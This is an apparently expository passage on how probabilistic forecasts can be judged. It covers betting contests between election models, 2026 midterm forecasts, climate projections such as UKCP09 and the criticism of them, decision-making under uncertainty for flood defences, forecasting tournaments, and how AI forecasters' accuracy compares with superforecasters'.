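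A sceptic who thought every election was a coin toss would put half the money on each candidate. Starting with £1 and betting at the odds implied by the forecasts of 71%, 89% and 50%, the sceptic would have had £1.72 after 2016, 97p after 2020 and still 97p after 2024. The three elections therefore provide almost no evidence for either the forecasts or the sceptic's view. Against a forecaster who gave Clinton 99%, however, the sceptic would have turned £1 into £50 when she lost. A single election can thus provide strong evidence against an extreme forecast, but almost none for or against a moderate one.

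Moderate errors still take centuries to expose. If the forecaster says 60% when the truth is 70%, a sceptic who knows the truth and follows the Kelly rule will see the money grow by about 2.2% an election, and will need about 140 elections on average to reach £20. A conventional test at the 5% level, with the number of elections fixed in advance, would need about 65 elections to have an even chance of rejecting the 60% forecasts. Both figures are lower than 340 because it is easier to show that one forecast is wrong than to show which of two is closer to the truth. Shafer's method takes longer than the conventional test because it allows the sceptic to check the result after every election and stop at any time.

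### Models that bet against each other

Election models update their forecasts daily, so one campaign yields hundreds of them, but a score based only on the final forecast ignores the rest. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) proposes a contest that uses them all. Each model gets some money and bets against the others by the Kelly rule. The organiser sets the odds so that every bet has a taker. If no model has a bet outstanding, the price is the average of the forecasts, weighted by each model's money. As in weather roulette, a model's money is multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the price implies.

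When the forecasts change, the organiser values each model's holdings at the new price and the models bet again. In Beuoy's example, two forecasters, Bob and Alice, estimate the home team's chance of winning a basketball game at the start of each quarter.

| Quarter | Bob | Alice | Price | Value of Bob's holdings | Value of Alice's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
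| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 | $59.45 |

After the first round of bets, Bob will have $61.54 if the home team wins and $28.57 if it loses. When he lowers his forecast to Alice's 50%, his holdings are worth an average of $45.05. He then loses again by reaching 80% a quarter later than she does. If the home team wins, their average Brier scores are both 0.145 because averaging ignores the order of the forecasts, but the contest rewards Alice for reaching 80% first.

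Beuoy tested the contest on a simulated volleyball-like game in which the first side to 100 points wins if it leads by at least two. In each of four set-ups, a correct model competed against a flawed one 10,000 times. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct model first after a single game.

| Flaw in the other model | Betting contest | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
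| Gives a side 53% of winning each point when the truth is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Gives 50% when the truth is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Responds to an irrelevant variable | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The contest was much better at detecting models whose forecasts changed for no good reason, but not always better at detecting a model with the wrong estimate. Its advantage grew when winnings carried over from one game to the next. Of 110 pairs of models with different estimates, the contest was the most accurate method for 50 after one game and for 98 after five.

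Unnecessary changes are easier to detect because a forecast should be a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) notes that a swing from 90% to 10% should therefore be very unlikely. If the forecasts are right, one that starts at 90% will fall to 10% at most one time in nine. The squared changes in a forecast that starts at 50% should add up to 0.25 on average, including the final jump to 0 or 100%. Ten moves between 40% and 60% would bring the total to 0.4 before any votes were counted. A single campaign can therefore provide evidence that a forecaster overreacts to news, although someone who said 50% every day would pass this test perfectly.

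So Beuoy's contest gets more information from each election, but it is still limited by the small number of elections. If the 70% and 60% forecasters never changed their numbers, each win for the candidate would multiply the ratio of the first forecaster's money to the second's by 7/6, and each loss would multiply it by 3/4. After ten elections and seven wins, the better forecaster, who said 70%, would have about 55% of the money. Even with frequent updates, the result may depend on very little evidence. When Beuoy ran two real basketball models through 84 playoff games and more than 31,000 plays, one last-second basket moved the leading model's share of the money from 47% to 69%.

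Scoring models by their bets against each other also carries a risk. Bob and Alice ended with the same forecast, so Alice would have won $9.45 even if the home team had lost. In an election, two models that use the same polls may converge on the same mistaken figure, and the model that reached it first would win money. Betting at real market prices avoids relying on the models alone, though those prices may reflect the same polls. Beuoy cites work by Rajiv Sethi and colleagues that took this approach for the 2024 elections, using prices from the betting site Polymarket.

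### The 2026 midterms

Forecasters and markets faced a new test in the congressional elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris 2026) compares the last forecasts made before the vote.

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
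| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi, a betting market | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

Morris ranks the forecasters by Brier score, which puts his own model first for the House and second for the Senate. With one outcome per chamber, this ranks them only by their confidence in the Democrats, and anyone who had said 100% would have beaten them all. The lowest House forecast he lists is Decision Desk HQ's 84%. The result favours 98% over 84% by a ratio of only 7 to 6, the same ratio that a single win for the candidate gives in the contest between the 70% and 60% forecasters.

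He also reports that on all 95 days from the start of August, his model beat Kalshi's forecast of who would control each chamber. These don't count as 95 separate successes, because his model gave the Democrats a higher chance than Kalshi did throughout, so their win guaranteed that it would come out ahead every day.

Individual races provide more evidence, though they share errors as states do. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's own panel of forecasters with the market in 16 races on the day before the election. The panel's average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still too close to call. By MacKay's formula, if the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 5 points, the gap would have a standard deviation of up to 0.0125 even with 16 independent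 races, so luck could plausibly produce a gap of 0.015. The races were also not independent. The panel gave the Democrats better chances than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and a good night for the party improved the panel's relative score in all three.

In a broader comparison, The New York Times found that markets did no better than forecasts for most of the campaign but improved on them near election day, as the forecasts and polls became stale (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that the analysis covered individual races and ranked Morris's own model first over the whole campaign. The markets' late advantage is plausible, because traders can react to news that no poll has yet measured. But all these races took place on the same night,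 and Morris acknowledges that very small differences in modelling could have put any of the leading forecasters first for the House.

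## Climate projections for this century

This century's climate will happen once, on one planet that follows one path of emissions, whereas the 2026 midterms settled hundreds of races in one night. Climatologists usually define climate as the statistics of weather over 30 years, so only two more complete periods fit before 2100. They tend to call their results projections instead of forecasts, because each one describes what would happen if emissions followed a particular path.

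### Forecasting a frequency

Bröcker, in *How to Interpret Probabilistic Forecasts (in Particular for Weather and Climate)*, points out that weather and climate forecasters use probabilities for different things. A 70% chance of rain tomorrow concerns an event that will either happen or not. A climatologist who gives probabilities for zero, one, two or more hurricanes a year in the future North Atlantic is forecasting the share of years that will have each number. No single year can confirm or refute that forecast, so we have to compare the forecast shares with those observed over many years.

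The distinction matters to anyone whose income depends on the outcome. Suppose someone receives a + b if an event happens and a if it doesn't. If the probability is q, the expected reward is a + bq, and its variance is

b²q(1 − q).

Now suppose the reward is an average over N years and nobody knows the long-run frequency of the event. Bröcker treats the frequency itself as random. If its mean is m and its variance is V, and the years are independent once the frequency is fixed, the variance of the average reward is

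b²[m(1 − m)/N + (1 − 1/N)V].

The first term shrinks as the years go by. The second grows towards b²V.

A hypothetical water company loses £10 million in every dry year. One forecaster knows that 20% of years will be dry. Another thinks the new climate will bring dry years either 10% or 30% of the time, with equal probability, so the mean m is 0.2 and the variance V is 0.01. Both expect an average loss of £2 million a year, but they differ on the standard deviation of that average.

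| Years averaged | Frequency known to be 20% | Frequency either 10% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4.00 million | £4.00 million |
| 10 | £1.26 million | £1.58 million |
| 30 | £0.73 million | £1.22 million |
| 100 | £0.40 million | £1.07 million |
| 1,000 | £0.13 million | £1.01 million |

Doubt about the frequency makes no difference for a single year, because an even mixture of 10% and 30% is 20%. Over many years, lucky and unlucky years cancel out, but a mistake about the frequency makes the estimate for every year wrong in the same direction, so the standard deviation in the last column never falls below £1 million, however long the company waits. The expected loss over 30 years is £60 million in both cases, but in the uncertain climate the company should prepare for a loss nearer £30 million or £90 million.

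The calculation is the same as for states that share a polling error. Here the correlation between years is 0.01/0.16, or about 0.06, so 30 years give about as much information as 11 independent years, and no number of years gives more than 16 independent years would.

Given what the second forecaster knows, 20% is the right probability for next year. But if they repeat it every year, they will eventually look miscalibrated, because the share of dry years will settle near 10% or 30%. They can avoid this by updating their forecast as they observe more years. After 3 dry years in 30, the probability that they live in the 30% climate falls to about 3%, and their forecast for the next year falls to about 11%. Annual forecasts can therefore become well calibrated even in a climate that nobody understood at first, but this doesn't help the company if it has to decide today whether to build a reservoir.

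One solution is to publish a probability for the frequency itself. Bröcker warns that this leads to awkward statements, such as a 50% chance that the chance of more than six tropical cyclones in a season will exceed 30%. But modellers do make the calculation. *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections* (2024) uses 100,000 simulations to separate uncertainty about model parameters from natural climate variability, much as Bröcker's formula separates its two terms.

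### Seasonal outlooks

Seasonal forecasts fall between weather forecasts and climate projections. They concern averages over months, and forecasters can check them, though slowly. In December 1994 the US Climate Prediction Center began issuing monthly outlooks in a new format for 102 areas of the country, with lead times from two weeks to a year. For temperature, each outlook gives the probability that a month or season will be cool, near normal or warm. The boundaries divide the years 1961 to 1990 equally among the three categories.

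Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, compared the first four years of these outlooks with what happened. On average, the forecasters gave warm and cool conditions about a one-third chance each. But the period was warmer and wetter than 1961–90, so the outlooks looked strongly biased towards cold and dry conditions and scored poorly overall.

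A modest shift in the climate can produce a large bias of this kind. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the average rises by half a standard deviation, 53% of seasons will count as warm and only 18% as cool. A forecaster who still gives each category a one-third chance will understate the chance of a warm season by 19 percentage points.

The outlooks were nevertheless informative. Wilks found that, at every lead time, warm seasons were consistently more common when the forecast probability of warmth was higher. The precipitation outlooks had similar resolution up to a few months ahead. Someone who had known about the bias could have corrected the probabilities without losing resolution. But, as with the Bank of England's errors after the pandemic, it was difficult to know in advance how long the new conditions would last.

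The effective sample was also smaller than the nearly 70,000 temperature forecasts the Center issued over the period, because the seasons overlapped and a typical map had no more than three major features. All of the forecasts came from 49 months of a single climate.

Mason (2011), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, describes the opposite mistake. In a warming climate, forecasters who always raise the probability of warmth will score well even if they can't predict how one year will differ from the next. Mason suggests scoring the trend and the year-to-year changes separately, or measuring forecasts against a more recent baseline. Either would keep a well-known trend from being mistaken for skill. In Hamill and Juras's example of two islands, well-known geography was mistaken for skill in the same way.

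Few seasonal forecasting services have existed for much more than two or three decades, so researchers often test their models on earlier years. The results can depend on very few cases. In an example from Mason, a model's forecasts of January–March rainfall at Kalbarri in Western Australia over 30 years had a correlation of 0.39 with observed rainfall, but the correlation was 0.08 without the three wettest years.

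Seasonal forecasters can still combine calibration with a test of how well decisions based on their forecasts turn out. Dutton, James and Ross (2013), in *Calibration and combination of dynamical seasonal forecasts*, used the past performance of two forecasting systems to correct and combine their probabilities. They then showed in a simulation that a trader could have profited by using the combined forecasts to trade a weather derivative, a contract whose payment depends on the weather. They worked for a company that sells such forecasts, but anyone could repeat the test on later seasons, which is not possible for projections of the 2080s.

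### How model runs become a probability

The simplest way to get a number from a set of climate models is to count how many show, say, wetter winters. Mason notes that people who publish such counts usually explain that they aren't probabilities. The models are not a random sample of all possible models, and many share the same simplifications. *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model* (2008) makes a similar point about seasonal forecasts, where combining several models improves skill but doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities.

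Britain's 2009 projections, UKCP09, were much more ambitious. Murphy, Sexton and colleagues (2009), in *UK Climate Projections science report*, give probabilities for areas 25 km across. With medium emissions, their central estimate for parts of southern England is that summers in the 2080s will be 4.2°C warmer than in 1961–90, with a 10% chance of less than 2.2°C and a 10% chance of more than 6.8°C. In parts of the far south, their central estimate for summer rainfall is a fall of about 40%, with an 80% chance of a fall between 6% and 65%.

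Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, reconstruct the method before criticising it. In outline, the UKCP09 team did the following:

1. They asked experts which uncertain settings in the Met Office's climate model mattered most, and what range was plausible for each. The experts chose 31 settings, such as how fast ice falls out of clouds. For most settings, the team treated the middle three quarters of the range as equally likely and reduced the probability to zero at the ends.
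2. They ran a simplified version of the model 280 times with different settings, and a fuller version 17 times.
3. Since so few runs can't cover every combination of 31 settings, they built an emulator, a statistical formula that estimates what the model would have produced with settings nobody had tried. They applied it to a million combinations.
4. They gave more weight to combinations that matched past observations.
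5. They allowed for errors that no choice of settings could remove. To estimate these, they treated each of 12 other climate models in turn as though it were the real world, found the settings that came closest to it, and measured the remaining difference.
6. They drew a final sample of 10,000 equally likely futures and used a regional model to add local detail.

The weighting in the fourth step follows Bayes' theorem. Suppose two combinations of settings seem equally plausible at first, and lead to warming of 3°C and 5°C. If past observations are three times as likely under the first, it gets a weight of 75% and the second gets 25%. The average projection then falls from 4°C to 3.5°C.

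A 10% chance of warming below 2.2°C therefore means, roughly, that 1,000 of the 10,000 sampled futures warm by less than that. Murphy and colleagues interpret the 10% as the degree to which the evidence supports that outcome, given their methods, and expect it to change as the evidence does. They stress that it isn't a frequency among real climates, because "there can only be one pathway of future climate".

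The probabilities also depend on emissions. The team knew of no accepted way to say how likely each emissions path was, so they published separate probabilities for low, medium and high emissions. If emissions follow a different path from all three, none of the published probabilities will apply exactly. The team also left out future volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun.

### The case against UKCP09, and the defence

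Frigg and colleagues accept that the world is warming, largely because of human activity, and that climate models have some skill over whole continents. They object to detailed local probabilities for the end of the century, mainly because the fifth step can't detect errors that all models share.

Suppose 12 models project an average warming of 4°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and all of them are 1°C too warm for the same reason. The shared error would not affect the differences between the projections, so comparing the models could not reveal it. The true warming of 3°C would be two standard deviations below the average. Frigg and colleagues therefore worry that the published range may be in the wrong place, which is worse than being slightly too narrow. Models of that generation did share errors. All of them made mountain ranges too smooth, for example, and even the best failed to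 simulate realistic "blocking", in which a stationary area of high pressure holds the weather in place for days or weeks.

They also doubt that the Met Office model was close enough to reality to correct in this way. In earlier work, Murphy and others had compared 53 versions of the model with observations of 32 features of the climate. Each version's average error was between 5 and 8 standard deviations of the observations, and some individual errors exceeded 20.

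The problem with the first step is that the probabilities depend on how the modeller describes the process, and the physics does not determine which description to use. Suppose the experts think that ice falls at a speed between 1 and 3 units. If every speed is equally likely, the chance of a speed below 2 is 50%. But a modeller could just as well describe the same process by how long ice stays in the cloud, which is proportional to 1 divided by the speed and so lies between 1/3 and 1. If every time is equally likely, the chance of a speed below 2 is 75%.

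Murphy and colleagues anticipated much of this. They agree that nobody can verify climate probabilities the way forecasters verify weather probabilities, because few past climate forecasts can be compared with outcomes. They propose judging the projections by whether the method covers the main known sources of uncertainty and whether the results hold up under reasonable changes to its assumptions. When they treated all the values in each range as equally likely, and then widened the ranges by 15%, the results changed only modestly. Frigg and colleagues reply that these were small changes, and that the tests didn't include anything like replacing a speed with a time.

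The team also withheld probabilities where the method seemed to fail. These were for the heat carried by evaporation, because the 12 other models differed too much from their own, and for snowfall, because the statistics implied a chance of large increases that no model run supported. For monthly temperatures, the correction for model error usually moved the result by less than half a degree. The largest shift was for Scotland in March, where the final figures gave a 15% chance of less warming than any model run produced. Murphy and colleagues thought the direction of that shift was physically credible but called its size "a cause for concern".

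The two sides hardly disagree about the facts of shared errors. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities can't represent errors common to all models. They argue that planners already rely on uncertain projections of population, technology and the economy, and that their own projections are at least as robust. Frigg and colleagues answer that people should use a probability in decisions only if it is solid enough to bet on. Frigg and colleagues also reject the suggestion that the figures weren't meant for such use, because the project's own worked examples used them to assess overheating in buildings and flood policy.

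Later statisticians have tried to model shared errors directly. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes models that separate the differences between climate models from the difference between all of them and the Earth. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) tests a method of this kind by leaving out one climate model at a time and predicting its temperatures from 2020 to 2100. Nearly all the prediction errors were within two standard errors, with almost no average bias. This test checks calibration by treating each climate model in turn as if it were the Earth. It can expose a method that is overconfident about the differences between models, but not a mistake that all the models share.

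For some local questions, the models may add nothing for decades. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) compares the average projection of 14 models for British rainfall with the assumption that rainfall won't change. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, assuming no change gives the better forecast until about 2025.

### How past projections turned out

Forecasts of average global temperature have a fairly good record, although local detail is disputed. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global warming, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. Some of the others missed because they assumed the wrong emissions. When the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and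 other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

The correction resembles the Bank of England's attempt to rerun its models with actual energy prices. But someone who built a sea wall based on the original projection was also affected by its error in emissions.

These forecasts were made before the outcome. They therefore provide better evidence than the demonstration in the annexes to the UK Climate Projections report that a Met Office model reproduces the main temperature changes from 1860 to 2000, because the model's developers already knew that record. Local forecasts have a shorter history. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Dessai and Hulme, which found that recent trends in the British climate fell broadly within the range of earlier official scenarios, though summer rainfall was the least clear case. Those scenarios had no probabilities, so the result doesn't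 show whether the ranges were the right width.

Although we observe only one path of the climate, the warming along it is strong evidence against a forecaster who expected none. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between two forecasters who both expected some. Suppose three forecasters expect the world to warm by 0.2°C, 0.1°C and 0°C a decade, each with a standard deviation of 0.05°C, and natural variability adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03°C to the measured trend. If that trend is 0.2°C a decade, it favours the first forecaster over the third by about 360 to 1, but over the second by only about 4 to 1.

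The width of a forecast range is even harder to check. Outcomes fall outside a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges one time in five. If summers in southern England warm by only 2°C by the 2080s, just below the UKCP09 range for medium emissions, that alone will be weak evidence that the range was wrong. Results from hundreds of other grid squares won't add much evidence, because one mistake about the global response to carbon dioxide would affect them all.

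### Odds that admit to an imperfect model

Planners may prefer not to depend on a probability that nobody can check until it is too late. One alternative is Judd's non-probabilistic odds, which add up to more than one. The forecaster chooses the smallest total that gives a customer who knows the true frequency no expected gain, averaged over all the frequencies the forecaster considers possible.

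For the water company's uncertain climate, the answer depends on how the customer bets. If the customer divides all their money between the outcomes each time, each of the odds is the forecaster's average probability mᵢ multiplied by e^α, where

α = E[Σ πᵢ log πᵢ] − Σ mᵢ log mᵢ

and the πᵢ are the possible true probabilities. In this example α is about 0.032. If the customer instead places a fixed small stake on whichever outcome is the better bet, we have to solve a different problem.

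| Forecaster's view of dry years | Customer's bets | Odds on a dry year | Odds against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, known | Either kind | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 10% or 30% | All their money, divided | 0.207 | 0.826 | 1.033 |
| 10% or 30% | Fixed stake on the better bet | 0.343 | 0.800 | 1.143 |

Unlike a probability of 20%, these odds depend on how much the forecaster trusts the forecast. The company can also use them directly. If it bets £10 million times the odds on a dry year, it is fully insured and pays the same amount whatever happens. Preventing the loss is better if it costs less than the bet. At £2.5 million a year, prevention costs more than the bet at the second row's odds (£2.07 million) but less than the bet at the third row's (£3.43 million). The excess over one therefore reflects the assumed customer as well as the forecaster's doubts.

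Judd tested the idea on sharp temperature drops at London's Heathrow airport over 183 days in 2005, against a simulated customer with much better information. The goal was to pay out nothing overall. With fixed stakes on forecasts ten days ahead, one version of the odds lost 130 units, while ordinary probabilities, with a minimum of 10% to limit large losses, lost 325. The method assumes that some setting of the model is correct, but in one of Judd's examples every run of the weather model missed what happened for a day and a half. Climate models with shared errors would also violate this assumption.

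### Sets of probabilities

Another approach is to give the company a range of probabilities and no average. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study the usual rule for such cases, which is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the probability of a dry year is 20%, the company expects to lose £2 million a year, so it shouldn't pay £2.5 million for prevention. If the range is 10% to 30%, the worst-case expected loss is £3 million, so under this rule it should pay.

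A threshold user who follows this rule acts on the top of the range. If the range ended at 24%, the company would make the opposite choice, so someone has to decide exactly where it ends. Grünwald and Halpern reply that boundaries are sometimes natural, as when the rules of a game make an event impossible, and that the rule is often less pessimistic than it sounds. Neither reply establishes where the range for British droughts should end.

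Calibration still matters here, but a forecaster who always says "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong. Grünwald and Halpern therefore look for methods that are "sharply" calibrated, meaning no other calibrated method gives narrower ranges.

A range of probabilities can also widen as information arrives. Suppose two fair coin tosses may be connected in an unknown way, so that they might always match or always differ. Before the first toss, the chance that the second lands heads is 50%. After the first lands heads, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. A planner who decides in advance how to respond to each possible observation may therefore choose differently from one who applies the same decision rule after seeing the observation. This complicates long-term planning, because planners often postpone their largest decisions until they have more evidence.

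### Plans that work in many futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making, which starts with plans instead of probabilities. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and only then ask how plausible those conditions are. They often compare plans by regret, which here means how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that occurs. The table gives invented costs of building and flooding, in billions of pounds, for three plans and three amounts of sea-level rise by 2100.

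| Plan | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| High wall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised if necessary | 1.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The flexible wall has the smallest maximum regret. It is also a good choice for people who do use probabilities but can't agree on them. If 0.5 m and 2 m were the only possibilities, the flexible wall would have the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of 2 m was between about 8% and 70%. Experts who put that chance at 15% and 60% could therefore agree to build it without settling whose estimate was better calibrated.

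London's flood defences follow a plan of this kind, the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012. It is designed for a rise of 90 cm by the end of the century, but the agency can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 m by bringing work forward or switching to larger defences. Under a 2023 update, the agency and its partners are to decide by 2040 how to replace or strengthen the Thames Barrier, and to have the chosen option working by 2070.

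The drawback of this flexibility is the 30-year delay between deciding to build new defences and opening them. If the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, it will rise another 30 cm in that time, and at 2 cm a year it will rise 60 cm. The agency therefore has to act on a forecast well before the old defences become inadequate. It can at least check shorter forecasts along the way, since the results of four separate ten-year forecasts of sea level could be known before 2070.

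Critics of these methods object that someone still has to decide which futures to take seriously. If the table also included a rise of 3 m, and the low wall would then cost £20 billion, the high wall £8 billion and the flexible wall £16 billion, the flexible wall's largest regret would become £8 billion. The high wall's would still be £4 billion, so the recommendation would change. A planner who leaves out the 3 m rise because it is too unlikely has judged its probability without stating a number, so nobody can check the calibration of that judgement. Supporters can reply that the table at least shows how much depends on the judgement, so a planner who wants to build the flexible wall has to explain why the 3 m rise should be left out.

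## Forecasting tournaments and the risk of human extinction

London's planners can check several ten-year forecasts of sea level before they need a new barrier. There is no such series for wars or coups, because each crisis differs from the last. Forecasting tournaments get around this by asking the same people hundreds of unrelated questions and putting all the answers on one calibration plot. A ceasefire in one country and a share sale in another might be grouped together only because a forecaster gave each a 70% chance.

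### The IARPA tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament to find better ways of answering geopolitical questions. IARPA compared five competing research teams by Brier score. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions to measure what improved accuracy. A short course in probability helped, and so did working in teams. Each year they put roughly the best 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters.

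They also averaged people's forecasts and then pushed the average away from 50%. If ten people say 70% for partly different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would probably be surer than any of the ten.

*False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than the competition's on more than 400 questions. The competition was IARPA's control group, the rival teams, and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

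IARPA wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones. It avoided questions on which hardly anyone could improve, such as whether the S&P 500 would rise tomorrow, and questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. Experts therefore chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013. The answers also had to be known soon, so that forecasters could learn from them.

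### What one curve for many questions measures

A tally of mixed questions is as valid as a tally of rainy days. But it covers only questions that somebody thought of, considered worth asking and worded clearly enough to settle, and a different set of questions could produce a different calibration curve.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, shows how much the mixture matters. He studied trades on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 75 cents looks like a 75% chance. On Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. Now suppose that 30% of the trades at this price concerned politics and 70% concerned weather. The pooled frequency would be

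0.3 × 88.6% + 0.7 × 69.1% = 75%.

The market would look perfectly calibrated even though its price was wrong for both subjects. With equal numbers of each, the frequency would be 79%, even though no forecast had changed. About two thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data concerned sport, so a single calibration curve for the whole exchange would mostly describe sport.

A much broader study by Dickerson and four colleagues, published in October 2026, covers about a million questions from four platforms. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes its main finding, that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. Errors appeared when the researchers looked at subjects separately. According to Belizovsky (2026), in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, the probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and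 too low for elections. The curve for conflicts is therefore a better guide to a forecast of war than the curve for all subjects, even though it rests on fewer cases.

The wording of questions also affects the curve. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions was no. Someone who forecast 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. If the organisers had reversed half the questions at random, for example by asking whether a law would fail rather than pass, about half the answers would have been yes, and the same forecasts would have been about 17 percentage points too low. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, makes a similar complaint about sport, where every match has a winner and a loser, so a market that gives each team 50% can't be miscalibrated.

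Choosing questions by difficulty can even make a calibrated forecaster look poorly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 20 happen. The organisers ask experts with better information which events are uncertain enough to be interesting, and keep 100 of them. If 12 of those 100 happen, events the forecaster gave a 2% chance will have happened 12% of the time. Dawid's theorem about coherent forecasters doesn't rule this out, because it covers only groups of events that someone could select using only what the forecaster knew.

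### A forecaster's score by their own expectations

Brier scores also depend on the questions, since anyone can get a low score by answering easy questions. Metaculus' *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing forecasters with themselves. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) for that forecast. Averaging this over all their forecasts gives the score they should expect if they have judged their own uncertainty correctly. If their actual score is higher, they were probably overconfident. For example, if an event's true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 90% expects a score of 0.09 but will average 0.17. One who says 60% expects 0.24 but will average 0.20, which is better than expected because the forecast was too cautious.

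In the post's example, the oracle of Delphi has a Brier score of 0.085. A perfect forecaster would score about the same on questions whose true chances were all about 9% or 91%, so the oracle must have answered many fairly easy questions.

For each forecast, a little algebra shows that

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The right-hand side has the same form as the tests that a hedging forecaster can pass by bookkeeping, so the comparison is a calibration test. It gives the most weight to forecasts near 0% and 100% and none to forecasts of 50%. In the invented record of 100 forecasts from the beginning of the report, the forecaster should have expected a score of 0.170 and got 0.174. The difference comes entirely from the one extra event in the 30% group, because the missing event in the 50% group has no weight. Luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.019, so a gap of 0.004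 is not evidence of poor calibration.

Metaculus points out that someone who always says 50% will match their expected score exactly, so comparing actual and expected scores can't replace a proper score. Metaculus tested the comparison only on simulated forecasts. In those simulations, exaggerating every forecast mainly changed forecasters' expected scores, while adding random errors mainly worsened their actual scores. Looking at both scores can therefore suggest what kind of mistake a forecaster makes.

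### How AI forecasters compare

The best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters by late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing forecasting contest. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. In late 2025, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would match them in November 2026.

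In July 2026, a few months earlier than expected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms. Those questions often concern new, one-off events, so they are harder to answer by looking up past rates.

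Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the AI systems are competing against people who are no longer forecasting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that access to data gives an advantage on many questions about weather, sport and finance, and that with enough entries some system will win by luck. The institute acknowledges that its comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

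Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by giving its professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems the same new questions. To score the AI team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by 100. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores.

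| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about a quarter of 1% less, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. The best four individual forecasters in the summer were still human. In the spring, the professionals had done better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team's wins were by larger margins, which nearly closed the gap.

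Both contests rank forecasters by proper scores rather than by calibration. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and, as Epoch AI explains, converts them to a scale on which an uninformed guess gets 50% and a perfect forecast gets 100%. Metaculus uses log scores relative to other forecasters.

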